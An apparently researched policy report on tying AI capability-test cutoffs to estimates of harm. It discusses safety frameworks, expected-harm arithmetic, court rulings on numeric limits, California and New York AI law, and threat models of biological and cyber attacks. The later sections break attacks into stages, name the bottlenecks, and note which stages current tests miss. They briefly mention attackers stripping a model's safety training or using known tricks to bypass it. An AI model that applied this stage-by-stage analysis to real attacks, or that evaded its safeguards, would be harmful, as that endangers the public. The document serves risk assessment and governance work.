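# Linking AI capability thresholds to estimates of real-world harm

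## What a capability threshold is and why its number needs a reason

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers extra duties or safeguards. It covers dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers test a model and, if it has reached the threshold, add protections, limit who can use it, or withhold it. They mostly write their thresholds in words, so testers also need a cutoff, the specific test score or ratio that counts as a sign that a model has reached the threshold. They then need a reason for choosing that number.

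For example, OpenAI's announcement of September 1, 2026, *Path to Astra*, placed its new model, Astra, at the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the lower level, "High", until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

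A safety framework is a developer's published statement of its capability thresholds and of what happens when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and by June 2025 more than a dozen developers had frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, describes the structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model gains a certain ability, certain protections must be in place. This lets a developer settle its response before the danger exists, without paying early for safeguards that no current model needs.

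Lawmakers have since built on these policies in California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The policies also keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its own policy.

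### Compute, capability and risk

A capability threshold is defined by an ability, as OpenAI's Critical level is. It falls between two other kinds of threshold, one based on compute and the other on risk. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on further obligations. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might be that no model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

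The closer a threshold is to harm, the harder it is to measure. Developers know a model's training compute early and almost exactly, but compute is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a compute limit can miss small models with harmful abilities and burden evaluators with many large models that have only benign ones, so it works best as a first filter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, relies on the compute thresholds in law, but its *Preparedness Framework* does not. Risk thresholds track danger more closely but are harder to measure. Aviation regulators could set them because they had records of failures and understood how aircraft fail, but there is little such history for advanced AI.

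Thresholds use capability as a compromise, mainly because a developer can test for it before release, for example by running a model through a hacking exercise on its own servers. Nobody can observe the harm a model does in the world until people can use it, and a developer that waited to observe an engineered epidemic would be too late to prevent it.

Whether an AI capability leads to harm depends partly on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect such outside factors, which makes the safeguards attached to them harder to justify and calibrate.

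The standard proposal for fixing this comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold concerns what society cares about, and it can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both biology and hacking. A company that sets its capability thresholds without that common unit may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in another. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

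However, Koessler and colleagues note that risk is hard to estimate. Incidents are few, the worst events are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers. A company that must stay under a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge which new requirements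 power plants need.

The estimate should inform the threshold without dictating it. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too loose, provided it has good reason to distrust the estimate or the ability brings large benefits. That is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it also gives a company a respectable way to set aside an estimate it dislikes.

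### Expected harm, baseline risk and uplift

Three quantities do most of the work in any attempt to tie a score to damage. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it can happen, usually per year. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it for each kind of attack as a product of three terms:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

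Baseline risk is the harm expected without the AI model. Subtracting it from the harm expected with the model gives the harm the model adds. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that criminals make 20 attempts a year to lock up the computers of small clinics for ransom, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The baseline risk is 20 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $10 million a year. A new model then raises the success rate to 8%, an uplift of 1.6 times, and leads a few more people to try, bringing the total to 25 attempts a year. Expected harm becomes 25 × 0.08 × $10 million, or $20 million a year, so the model adds $10 million a year.

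If such attacks were ten times rarer to begin with, the same uplift would add only $1 million. The harm from a given ratio depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues therefore want increases in risk expressed in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic compared risk before safeguards with the world as it was in 2023, while Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other advanced models, did not. In the clinic example, suppose AI models already on the market had pushed attempts to 24 and the success rate to 7.5%. Expected harm would then already be $18 million, and the new model would add $2 million by Meta's method and $10 million by Anthropic's. By Meta's method, five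 releases in a row could each add $2 million without any of them looking alarming, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but it holds a careful developer to a standard that its competitors may have abandoned.

### The argument for a stated link to harm

The demand that a cutoff come with a reason can be set out in four steps.

1. What justifies a duty that burdens a developer is the harm it prevents.
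2. A test score is not a harm.
3. So whoever attaches the duty to a score must state how the score bears on harm.
4. Other people must be able to check that statement.

Hardly anyone disputes the second step, although the terminology has sometimes made it less clear. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of capability that had no likelihood of harm attached.

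The first step is more contentious. Preventing harm is only one of several reasons for imposing a duty. Regulators in other fields accept some risks because the people exposed have consented, or because the operator uses the best available technology, and neither test requires an estimate of the harm prevented. Such an estimate is also hard to make for some dangers. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on the speed of AI progress because they see no feasible way to model how that progress would lead to harm. A defender of the first step can reply that people worry about the speed only because of what might follow from it.

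People disagree about how much has to be stated in the third step. The same authors propose that stronger safeguards begin when a model can complete a full simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. They also estimate the financial harm, but they write that the trigger does not depend on this estimate and would stay the same if the estimate were revised, because the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is significant in itself. They add that the harm model explains why this change matters. Some readers will find that explanation a sufficient link to harm. Others will object that it does not give the size of the harm, so they cannot tell whether the harm is large enough to justify the safeguards.

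The argument for the fourth step is that the developer has an incentive to estimate low, but checking may be impossible where it matters most. Anterola and colleagues concede that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to validate their stage-by-stage probabilities against outcomes. Outsiders could still check the reasoning, the inputs and the choice of experts, though whether that is enough is disputed.

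Published frameworks often stop before the third step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's policy partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but finds no explicit connection between that definition and the policy's capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes threshold definitions across the industry as largely qualitative, based on capability, or both. Statutes that define catastrophe in deaths and dollars do not by themselves connect those harms to capability thresholds either.

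### A cutoff of 60% on a virology test

Imagine a developer that applies extra safeguards to any model scoring 60% or more on a 100-question test of practical virology. Before 60 has better support than 50 or 70, someone needs to know:

- which step in making or using a weapon the questions stand for, and whether that step is a bottleneck, meaning one that stops most attempts and that AI help might remove;
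- what specialists and novices score on the test unaided;
- how much better novices do at the real task, as opposed to the test, when they work with a model that scores 50, 60 or 70;
- how many people would try, and how many of them could get hold of the model;
- how many deaths a success would cause, and how many to expect without the model;
- how much added harm is too much;
- what the safeguards cost, since a lower cutoff catches more models.

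Access is easy to overlook because it is not part of the score. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related complaint that existing thresholds govern what developers must do but leave largely open who may obtain the capability. Even in old industries, there is no agreed level of acceptable risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly likelihoods that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

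With those facts in hand, a developer could estimate the harm a model adds at each score. Here are two invented results, in expected deaths per year:

| Model's score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 16 |

In case A, expected harm jumps somewhere between scores of 60 and 70. A cutoff of 70 would come too late and one of 50 would burden models that add little danger, so people with quite different tolerances for risk could accept 60. In case B, harm rises without a jump, so the right cutoff depends on how much harm a person will accept. Someone whose limit is ten expected deaths a year would choose 60, while someone whose limit is four would choose 50 from the same data. In a third possible case, expected harm barely changes between 50 and 70 because the test covers knowledge that attackers already had or didn't need. The data then support no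 cutoff in that range, and the developer needs another test.

The score is uncertain. A model with a 60% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would score between about 50 and 70 on 19 out of 20 such tests, so a developer could not reliably distinguish between the three candidate cutoffs with a single run. Weak prompting or too little computing power can also lower the score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to allow for such errors with a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that they often leave it out. With a margin, a developer that judges that the danger begins at 60 might set its cutoff at 50.

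## What courts and statutes ask of a numeric safety limit

For half a century, courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on limits for chemicals in the air, metals in sewage and the running times of police recruits. Their decisions give a fair idea of what makes a number legally defensible. A judge looks at what the law allows a limit to be for, such as protecting workers from significant harm, and asks whether the people who set it gave reasons and evidence that tie it to that purpose. The judge does not decide whether the number is the best one, so a good number can still fail. Courts rejected two of the limits discussed below, and both were later adopted again, unchanged, with the evidence that had been missing.

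### How much evidence of danger is enough

Benzene, an industrial chemical also found in gasoline, can cause leukemia at high exposures. From 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed up to 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air, averaged over eight hours, and in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. Unless someone proved that a certain level of a carcinogen was safe, OSHA's general policy was to assume that no level was and to set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage. Industry groups challenged the new benzene limit in court.

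OSHA had little evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 ppm. Nobody disputed that blood disorders could appear at 25 to 40 ppm. For leukemia, OSHA first relied on a study of two Ohio factories whose workers had at least five times the expected rate, but it later acknowledged that the study did not show harm below 25 ppm. The only remaining study was by Dow Chemical, where three of 594 workers had died of leukemia, against an expected 0.2, after exposures that apparently never exceeded 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other carcinogens and because workers with much higher benzene exposure had no leukemia deaths.

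The Supreme Court threw out OSHA's new limit of 1 ppm. The statute defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, read this to mean that OSHA had to find a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 ppm before tightening it. He reasoned that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, just as people consider driving safe despite its risks. OSHA had not found a significant risk at 10 ppm. It had asked the public only whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, and had concluded that the benefits were "likely" to be "appreciable".

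Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or reach scientific certainty. In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act if regularly breathing gasoline vapor killed one person in a thousand. Between those extremes OSHA could use its judgment, and it could make cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientists supported them. Only two other justices joined this passage on proof, though lower courts have since applied it.

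OSHA might have shown that the risk was significant by using its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is within a factor of two of Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. But OSHA dismissed the estimate and relied on its general policy. In 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with estimates of the leukemia deaths the change would prevent.

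Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that the Court was making workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. A federal appeals court had faced the same problem four years earlier in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Makers of lead additives argued that nobody had shown that lead from car exhaust, as opposed to lead from food or paint, had harmed anyone. The statute let EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the court upheld the limits by five votes to four. It reasoned that danger comes before harm, so EPA could act on a risk. EPA could rely on many suggestive studies together, even if none was decisive alone. It could also consider probability and severity together, as estimates of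 expected harm do by multiplying them, so a small chance of a grave harm might justify as much regulation as a large chance of a lesser one.

In the European Union, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) set a limit on precaution, though the case concerned a ban rather than a numeric limit. In 1998 the Council of the EU had withdrawn its approval of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk, but the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court held that authorities may act before they can prove that a risk is real or say how large it is, but they need scientific evidence for it, and a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. They may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they give scientific reasons of at least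 equal weight.

Under that standard, a regulator could act before an AI-assisted epidemic occurred, relying on experiments in which novices did better at laboratory work with a model's help. A purely hypothetical scenario would not be enough evidence.

### Why this number and not another

Showing that something is dangerous does not settle where the limit should be. In 1989 OSHA issued a single rule covering 428 substances in workplace air, which lowered 212 limits, created 164 and left 52 unchanged. OSHA grouped the substances because it had completed only 24 regulations for individual substances since its creation, and at that pace the backlog would take decades to clear. It estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

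Judge Peter Fay (1992), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, canceled all 428 limits. OSHA could regulate many substances at once, but each limit needed its own evidence, and the total of 683 deaths was not evidence that any particular limit would save anyone. The limit for bismuth telluride, for instance, seemed to be based on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no study for aluminum welding fumes.

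OSHA replied that it had applied safety factors, which set a limit below the level at which studies show harm. Scientists often use them because a small study can miss a real effect. But OSHA had picked a separate factor for each substance without explaining how. About 90% of its limits also matched the recommendations of a professional body of industrial hygienists. Fay did not object to OSHA relying on outside experts, provided it explained in its own words why their numbers met the statute's criteria.

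Labor unions had also sued because they thought many of the limits were too weak, and the court agreed that OSHA had not justified those limits either. OSHA expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 exposed workers at its new limit for vinyl bromide. It said it had not set the limit lower because it lacked time and resources.

Because of the ruling, OSHA revoked the new limits in 1993, and the earlier ones applied again (OSHA, *Air Contaminants*, 1993). Most of those dated from 1971, when Congress had let the agency adopt existing standards wholesale, without hearings. Yet the court thought that most or all of the 428 substances probably posed a significant risk at some level. Requiring separate reasons for each new limit, but not for old ones, can leave a weaker limit in force with no better support.

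EPA ran into a different problem with sewage sludge, which farmers and cities spread on land as fertilizer. In 1993 it set caps on ten metals, and sludge that met the strictest set of caps was exempt from further record-keeping and labeling rules. EPA later described each cap in that set as the lower of a risk-based number and the 99th percentile of concentrations in a national survey of sludge.

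For the risk-based number, EPA traced 14 routes by which a metal could reach people, animals or crops and worked out how much of it a hectare of soil could safely hold. For arsenic the answer was 41 kilograms. EPA then assumed that each hectare would receive 10 metric tons of sludge a year for 100 years, which gave the cap:

41 kg of arsenic ÷ 1,000 metric tons of sludge = 41 mg of arsenic per kg of sludge

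For chromium and selenium, EPA used the percentile as the cap because it was lower. In *Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994), Judge Patricia Wald sent those caps back to the agency because the statute called for limits based on reasonably anticipated harm, and the percentile reflected only what sludge contained. EPA defended the caps as a margin of safety, but Wald answered that a margin of safety has to come from an analysis of risk, not merely from making a cap stricter. EPA also argued that current practice was safe and should not get worse, but that did not show that sludge with more chromium would be unsafe.

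Some of the risk-based limits failed as well. EPA had based its selenium limit on a small child who eats sludge every day for up to five years, then applied it to highway medians and roadside cemeteries. Its limit on chromium in soil, 3,000 kilograms per hectare, was the highest concentration for which it had data, and the data showed no danger to crops at that level. Wald accepted that the agency could err on the side of protection but did not allow it to guess.

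People who set cutoffs for AI face a similar temptation to put them just above the best score of models already on the market, since nothing terrible has happened yet, or at the highest score anyone has studied. Either cutoff would be based on existing models and would not show whether a few more points would add harm.

### A passing score

The closest case to a test cutoff concerns SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, which in 1991 began requiring applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. In the years at issue, 55.6% of men and 6.7% of women passed. US employment law allows a test that excludes one sex so disproportionately only if the employer can show that it is job-related and a business necessity.

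SEPTA's consultant, an exercise physiologist, had asked 20 experienced officers what the work required. They thought it reasonable to expect an officer to run a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes. The consultant rejected this standard because he thought anyone could meet it. He first chose an aerobic capacity of 50 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, but lowered it to 42.5, which corresponds to the 12-minute run, because the higher figure would have excluded so many women. After the lawsuit began, SEPTA hired statisticians, who found that fitter officers made more arrests.

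In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Judge Carol Los Mansmann held that such a cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. Neither the consultant's expertise alone nor the arrest figures, which showed at most that "more is better", could justify the number. One of SEPTA's statisticians had testified that because arrests rose in a straight line with fitness, the data could justify any cutoff. Choosing an AI cutoff is difficult for the same reason when expected harm rises steadily with the capability score, with no jump to show where the cutoff belongs.

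The appeals court sent the case back for more evidence, and three years later Judge Maryanne Barry (2002), in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, upheld the same 12-minute cutoff. The trial judge had accepted a study of 12 job standards, in which people who passed the run met the standards 70% to 90% of the time and those who failed met them 5% to 20% of the time. The women who sued argued that some people who failed the run could still do parts of the job. The court replied that, by this logic, a cutoff would be too strict if it excluded anyone with even a 1% chance of success. It interpreted "minimum qualifications" to mean that a person is likely to be able to do the job.

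Judge Theodore McKee dissented. He pointed out that SEPTA had once hired a woman who failed the run, through a clerical error, and later decorated her and repeatedly nominated her for Officer of the Year. Serving officers had often failed too, with no demonstrable effect on public safety. His objection to the evidence had some merit, because comparing everyone who passes with everyone who fails shows only that the two groups differ greatly. A cutoff of 12 and a half minutes might have separated them almost as well, so the study supported a cutoff near 12 minutes more than it supported 12 minutes exactly.

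Similar evidence for an AI cutoff would show that novices usually complete a dangerous step with models that score above the cutoff and seldom with models that score below it. Such evidence would be stronger than what supports most test scores, and it would still leave some choice about where to set the cutoff.

*Lanning* is a guide to evidence, but it is not a precedent for AI. Its strict standard applied only because the test shut out women, and even in employment law the standard has critics. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* calls it "extrastatutory" and objects that it stops employers from testing for the best candidates when a merely adequate one would pass. Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. An overly strict running test keeps capable people out of a job, while an AI cutoff set too low burdens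 developers and users, and one set too high exposes everyone else to harm. This difference is a reason to require less proof for a low cutoff.

### What AI law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

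New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the first figure at 100 people and would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

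These figures describe how severe an event must be, but a developer has to decide how probable it must be before the risk counts as "material". The damage figure is also hard to compare with estimates of cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts property damage from one incident, whereas those estimates usually add up losses over a year. If a model helped criminals steal $5,000 from each of a million people in unconnected frauds, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion.

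Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not have to show that it originally set them in the right place. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. For each of the main systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must also justify how their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. These requirements are much closer to what the courts asked of OSHA and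 EPA, although the developer still chooses the tiers and makes the first decision about what risk is acceptable.

So far these laws have produced little precision. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed the thresholds for hacking in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that government thresholds were vague and most industry ones were not based on specific threat models. They note that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, sorts AI-enabled cyber offenses into tiers and considers how novel, persistent and automated an attack is. These criteria are sensible, but they don't set a numeric limit.

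### A developer's own threshold and a government's

A duty to publish and follow one's own threshold requires only consistency. If a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards at 60% on a virology test, then releases a model that scores 63% without them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival that had set its cutoff at 90%, for no good reason, could release the same model without them and be in compliance. The duty may also discourage precision, since it is much easier to prove that a company ignored a number than that it ignored a phrase like "meaningful uplift". Publication does let outsiders compare the two companies and ask the rival why it chose 90%.

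A cutoff that a US agency imposed on every developer would have to survive the kind of review that OSHA and EPA faced. Suppose a statute told the agency to prevent significant risks of biological attack, and the agency chose a cutoff of 60% on the virology test. It would have to find that models scoring around 60% pose such a risk when developers release them without safeguards. Uncertain evidence could be enough, since OSHA and EPA lost where they had not explained how the number followed from the harm, not because their evidence was uncertain. The agency would also have to explain why it chose 60% in particular. It could not rely only on its experts' preference, the greater danger of higher scores, or the fact that today's best model scores 58%. A cutoff on a hacking test would need its own evidence and reasoning.

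Much would depend on the wording of the statute, as the difference between *Ethyl* and the benzene case suggests. A legislature can also write the number into the law, as California did when it applied SB 53 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. US courts generally ask only whether legislators could have had a rational basis for such a number, and don't require studies to support it. This makes a number in a statute easier to defend than one set by an agency, even when the evidence for it is weaker. However, only the legislature can update it as tests and models change.

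An agency with thin evidence can also require monitoring below the limit, as OSHA did for benzene. Its rule required medical examinations and regular air monitoring once exposure passed 0.5 ppm, half the limit, and industry did not challenge that part. Stevens thought such monitoring would let the agency keep checking the assumptions behind a limit and give it grounds to lower the limit if it proved too high. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to report test results and misuse once a model scores 50%, but require full safeguards only at 60%.

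## Threat models: which step of an attack a test stands for

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model could help. It starts with an actor, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that exploits a software flaw to lock a small company's files. A developer needs a threat model before it can treat a virology test score as evidence about harm.

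There are too many combinations of actor, target and method to study them all. For hacking, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with standard lists of each, which give 560 combinations. It drops unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense networks. It favors attacks that have happened before and attacks where AI would make people more skilled, let them attack more often, or make something new possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then models nine scenarios step by step.

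Developers' published threat models can be vague about the steps of an attack. Meta writes that it maps the causal pathways to catastrophe, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Meta could identify the individual steps more precisely. Unless a developer lists the steps, outsiders can't tell which one its test measures.

### Novices, scientists and states

A model that can explain a standard laboratory procedure and work out why an attempt failed might help a novice a lot but a trained virologist very little. To assess the danger from novices, a developer should test whether the model supplies ordinary expertise, ideally by watching beginners use it on practical tasks. To assess the danger from trained scientists, the developer needs to test the model on problems that specialists find hard, such as designing something new. A state program can already hire specialists,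 so the developer should assess how much the model would speed up or expand the program's work.

Anthropic has separate biological thresholds for the first two groups. The lower one covers people with basic technical backgrounds who seek known weapons, and the upper one covers experts who seek novel ones. According to *BioTIER* (July 2026), a paper on biological safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 had protections suited to the lower threshold but had not crossed the upper one. Anterola and colleagues say state programs fall outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. They add that many tests focus on novices, which makes it hard to tell how close models are to giving experts dangerous help.

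Hacking thresholds have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from AI at first but could do the most damage. These attackers are also the hardest to study, because nobody can run a realistic trial in which state hackers attack espionage targets.

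The choice of actor also affects how testers run a test. A sophisticated attacker might remove a model's safety training, while a novice would probably rely on well-known tricks for getting around it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses short hacking puzzles to measure how much AI helps human hackers, but calls for tests of the whole attack, from scouting a target to the final objective, when the AI itself is the attacker.

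### Finding the bottleneck

Once a developer has chosen an actor and listed the steps of an attack, it can look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most attempts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a bottleneck assessment in which specialists study past cases and name the barrier that an AI system should not be able to overcome. The developer then builds a test for that barrier and sets its difficulty by comparison with people, often experts. For example, if laboratory skill stops most novices, the test measures whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures.

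If the model does badly on a bottleneck the experts named, the developer can argue that the barrier would remain even if everyone had access to the model. This argument depends on the experts having named a step that attackers actually need. If the model does well on every bottleneck, the developer adds safeguards or moves on to a fuller simulation of the attack.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to base that choice on data. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven representative types of attack. They used breach records and expert interviews to find the stages that took attackers the most time, effort and knowledge, then assembled 50 unpublished challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hard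 ones. That score is long out of date, but the gaps they found in other people's tests are still instructive. Testers had concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked stages such as gathering information about a target, where models already showed significant potential.

A step that takes a lot of time or money does not always stop many attackers. If it takes months but nearly always works, patient attackers get through it, and AI would mainly let them attack more often. Murray and colleagues therefore put more weight on each step's chance of success than on the time or money it takes.

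### The arithmetic of steps and routes

When every step of an attack must succeed, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for each step:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones.

Some steps offer alternatives. A hacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of the two to work. If the routes have chances a and b, and failing at one does not make failing at the other more likely, then:

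chance of completing the step = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In a hypothetical four-step attack, the attacker at first has one way to obtain materials, with a 20% chance of working. A second, independent way with the same chance raises the chance of completing that step to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

| Change | Planning | Materials | Production | Delivery | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.40% |
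| Planning twice as likely to succeed | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.80% |
| Second route to materials | 40% | 36% | 10% | 50% | 0.72% |
| Both changes | 80% | 36% | 10% | 50% | 1.44% |
| Every step 1.5 times as likely to succeed | 60% | 30% | 15% | 75% | 2.03% |

Anterola and colleagues argue that even a great deal of help with information may not raise the chance of a biological attack much while the physical stages stay hard. In the example, a model that made planning certain to succeed would still leave the attacker with a 1% chance of success, because the other three steps together succeed only 1% of the time. If planning already had an 80% chance of success without the model, because the information was in libraries, perfect help would raise the overall chance only from 0.8% to 1%.

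This is less reassuring when a success would be catastrophic. Going from 0.4% to 0.8% is a small change in probability, but it doubles expected harm. If each success killed 100,000 people, expected deaths per attempt would rise from 400 to 800. In this calculation, doubling the chance of success at any step doubles expected harm. A bottleneck matters more because its chance of success can rise further. Planning can become at most 2.5 times as likely to succeed, while production can become up to ten times as likely.

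Adding the second route to materials raises the attack's chance of success almost as much as doubling the chance of successful planning, even though the second route is no more likely to succeed than the first. An analyst who assumed a single route with a 20% chance, when attackers really had three such routes, would estimate the whole attack's chance of success at 0.4% instead of 0.98%. Anterola and colleagues warn of this error for the acquisition and delivery stages of a biological attack. The formula overstates the effect of extra routes if the same lack of money or skill blocks all of them, or if the attacker has time to try only one.

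In the last row of the table, the model helps a little at every step, which makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. A bottleneck test could miss this increase because it looks only at production, the hardest step. The chance of success there rises from 10% to 15%, which a developer might reasonably call minor.

### Which biological stages have tests

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and list the tests that bear on each. As of July 2026, coverage was uneven:

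| Stage | Main barrier | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Information | Long written questions, now saturated (models score too high for the test to tell them apart) |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening | An OpenAI test with unpublished methods |
| Enhancement | Hands-on know-how | Several, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not yet saturated |
| Formulation | Hands-on know-how | Partly covered by a troubleshooting test that only OpenAI used |
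| Delivery | Physical and operational | None specific to the stage |
| Evasion | Institutional safeguards | None listed |

Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering every step of an attack, but outsiders cannot replicate them. Even where a test exists, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that success on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory.

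A cutoff of 60% on a practical virology test would therefore mainly concern one stage in the middle of the sequence. Anterola and colleagues similarly propose a biological threshold in which an expert-level virology score is only a precondition, which models already meet. The threshold would be crossed if the estimated chance of a successful attack also rose by a large amount, with most of the rise coming from acquisition, formulation and delivery. They cannot use this threshold yet because nobody has collected the necessary estimates for those stages.

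The physical barriers may also weaken. Anterola and colleagues point to biological design software, automated laboratories and AI systems that guide people through lab work. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon, but they conclude that the barriers are eroding and that developers should keep measuring them. Without a test specific to delivery, a developer cannot directly detect whether the delivery barrier is weakening.

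### Attackers who skip the tested step

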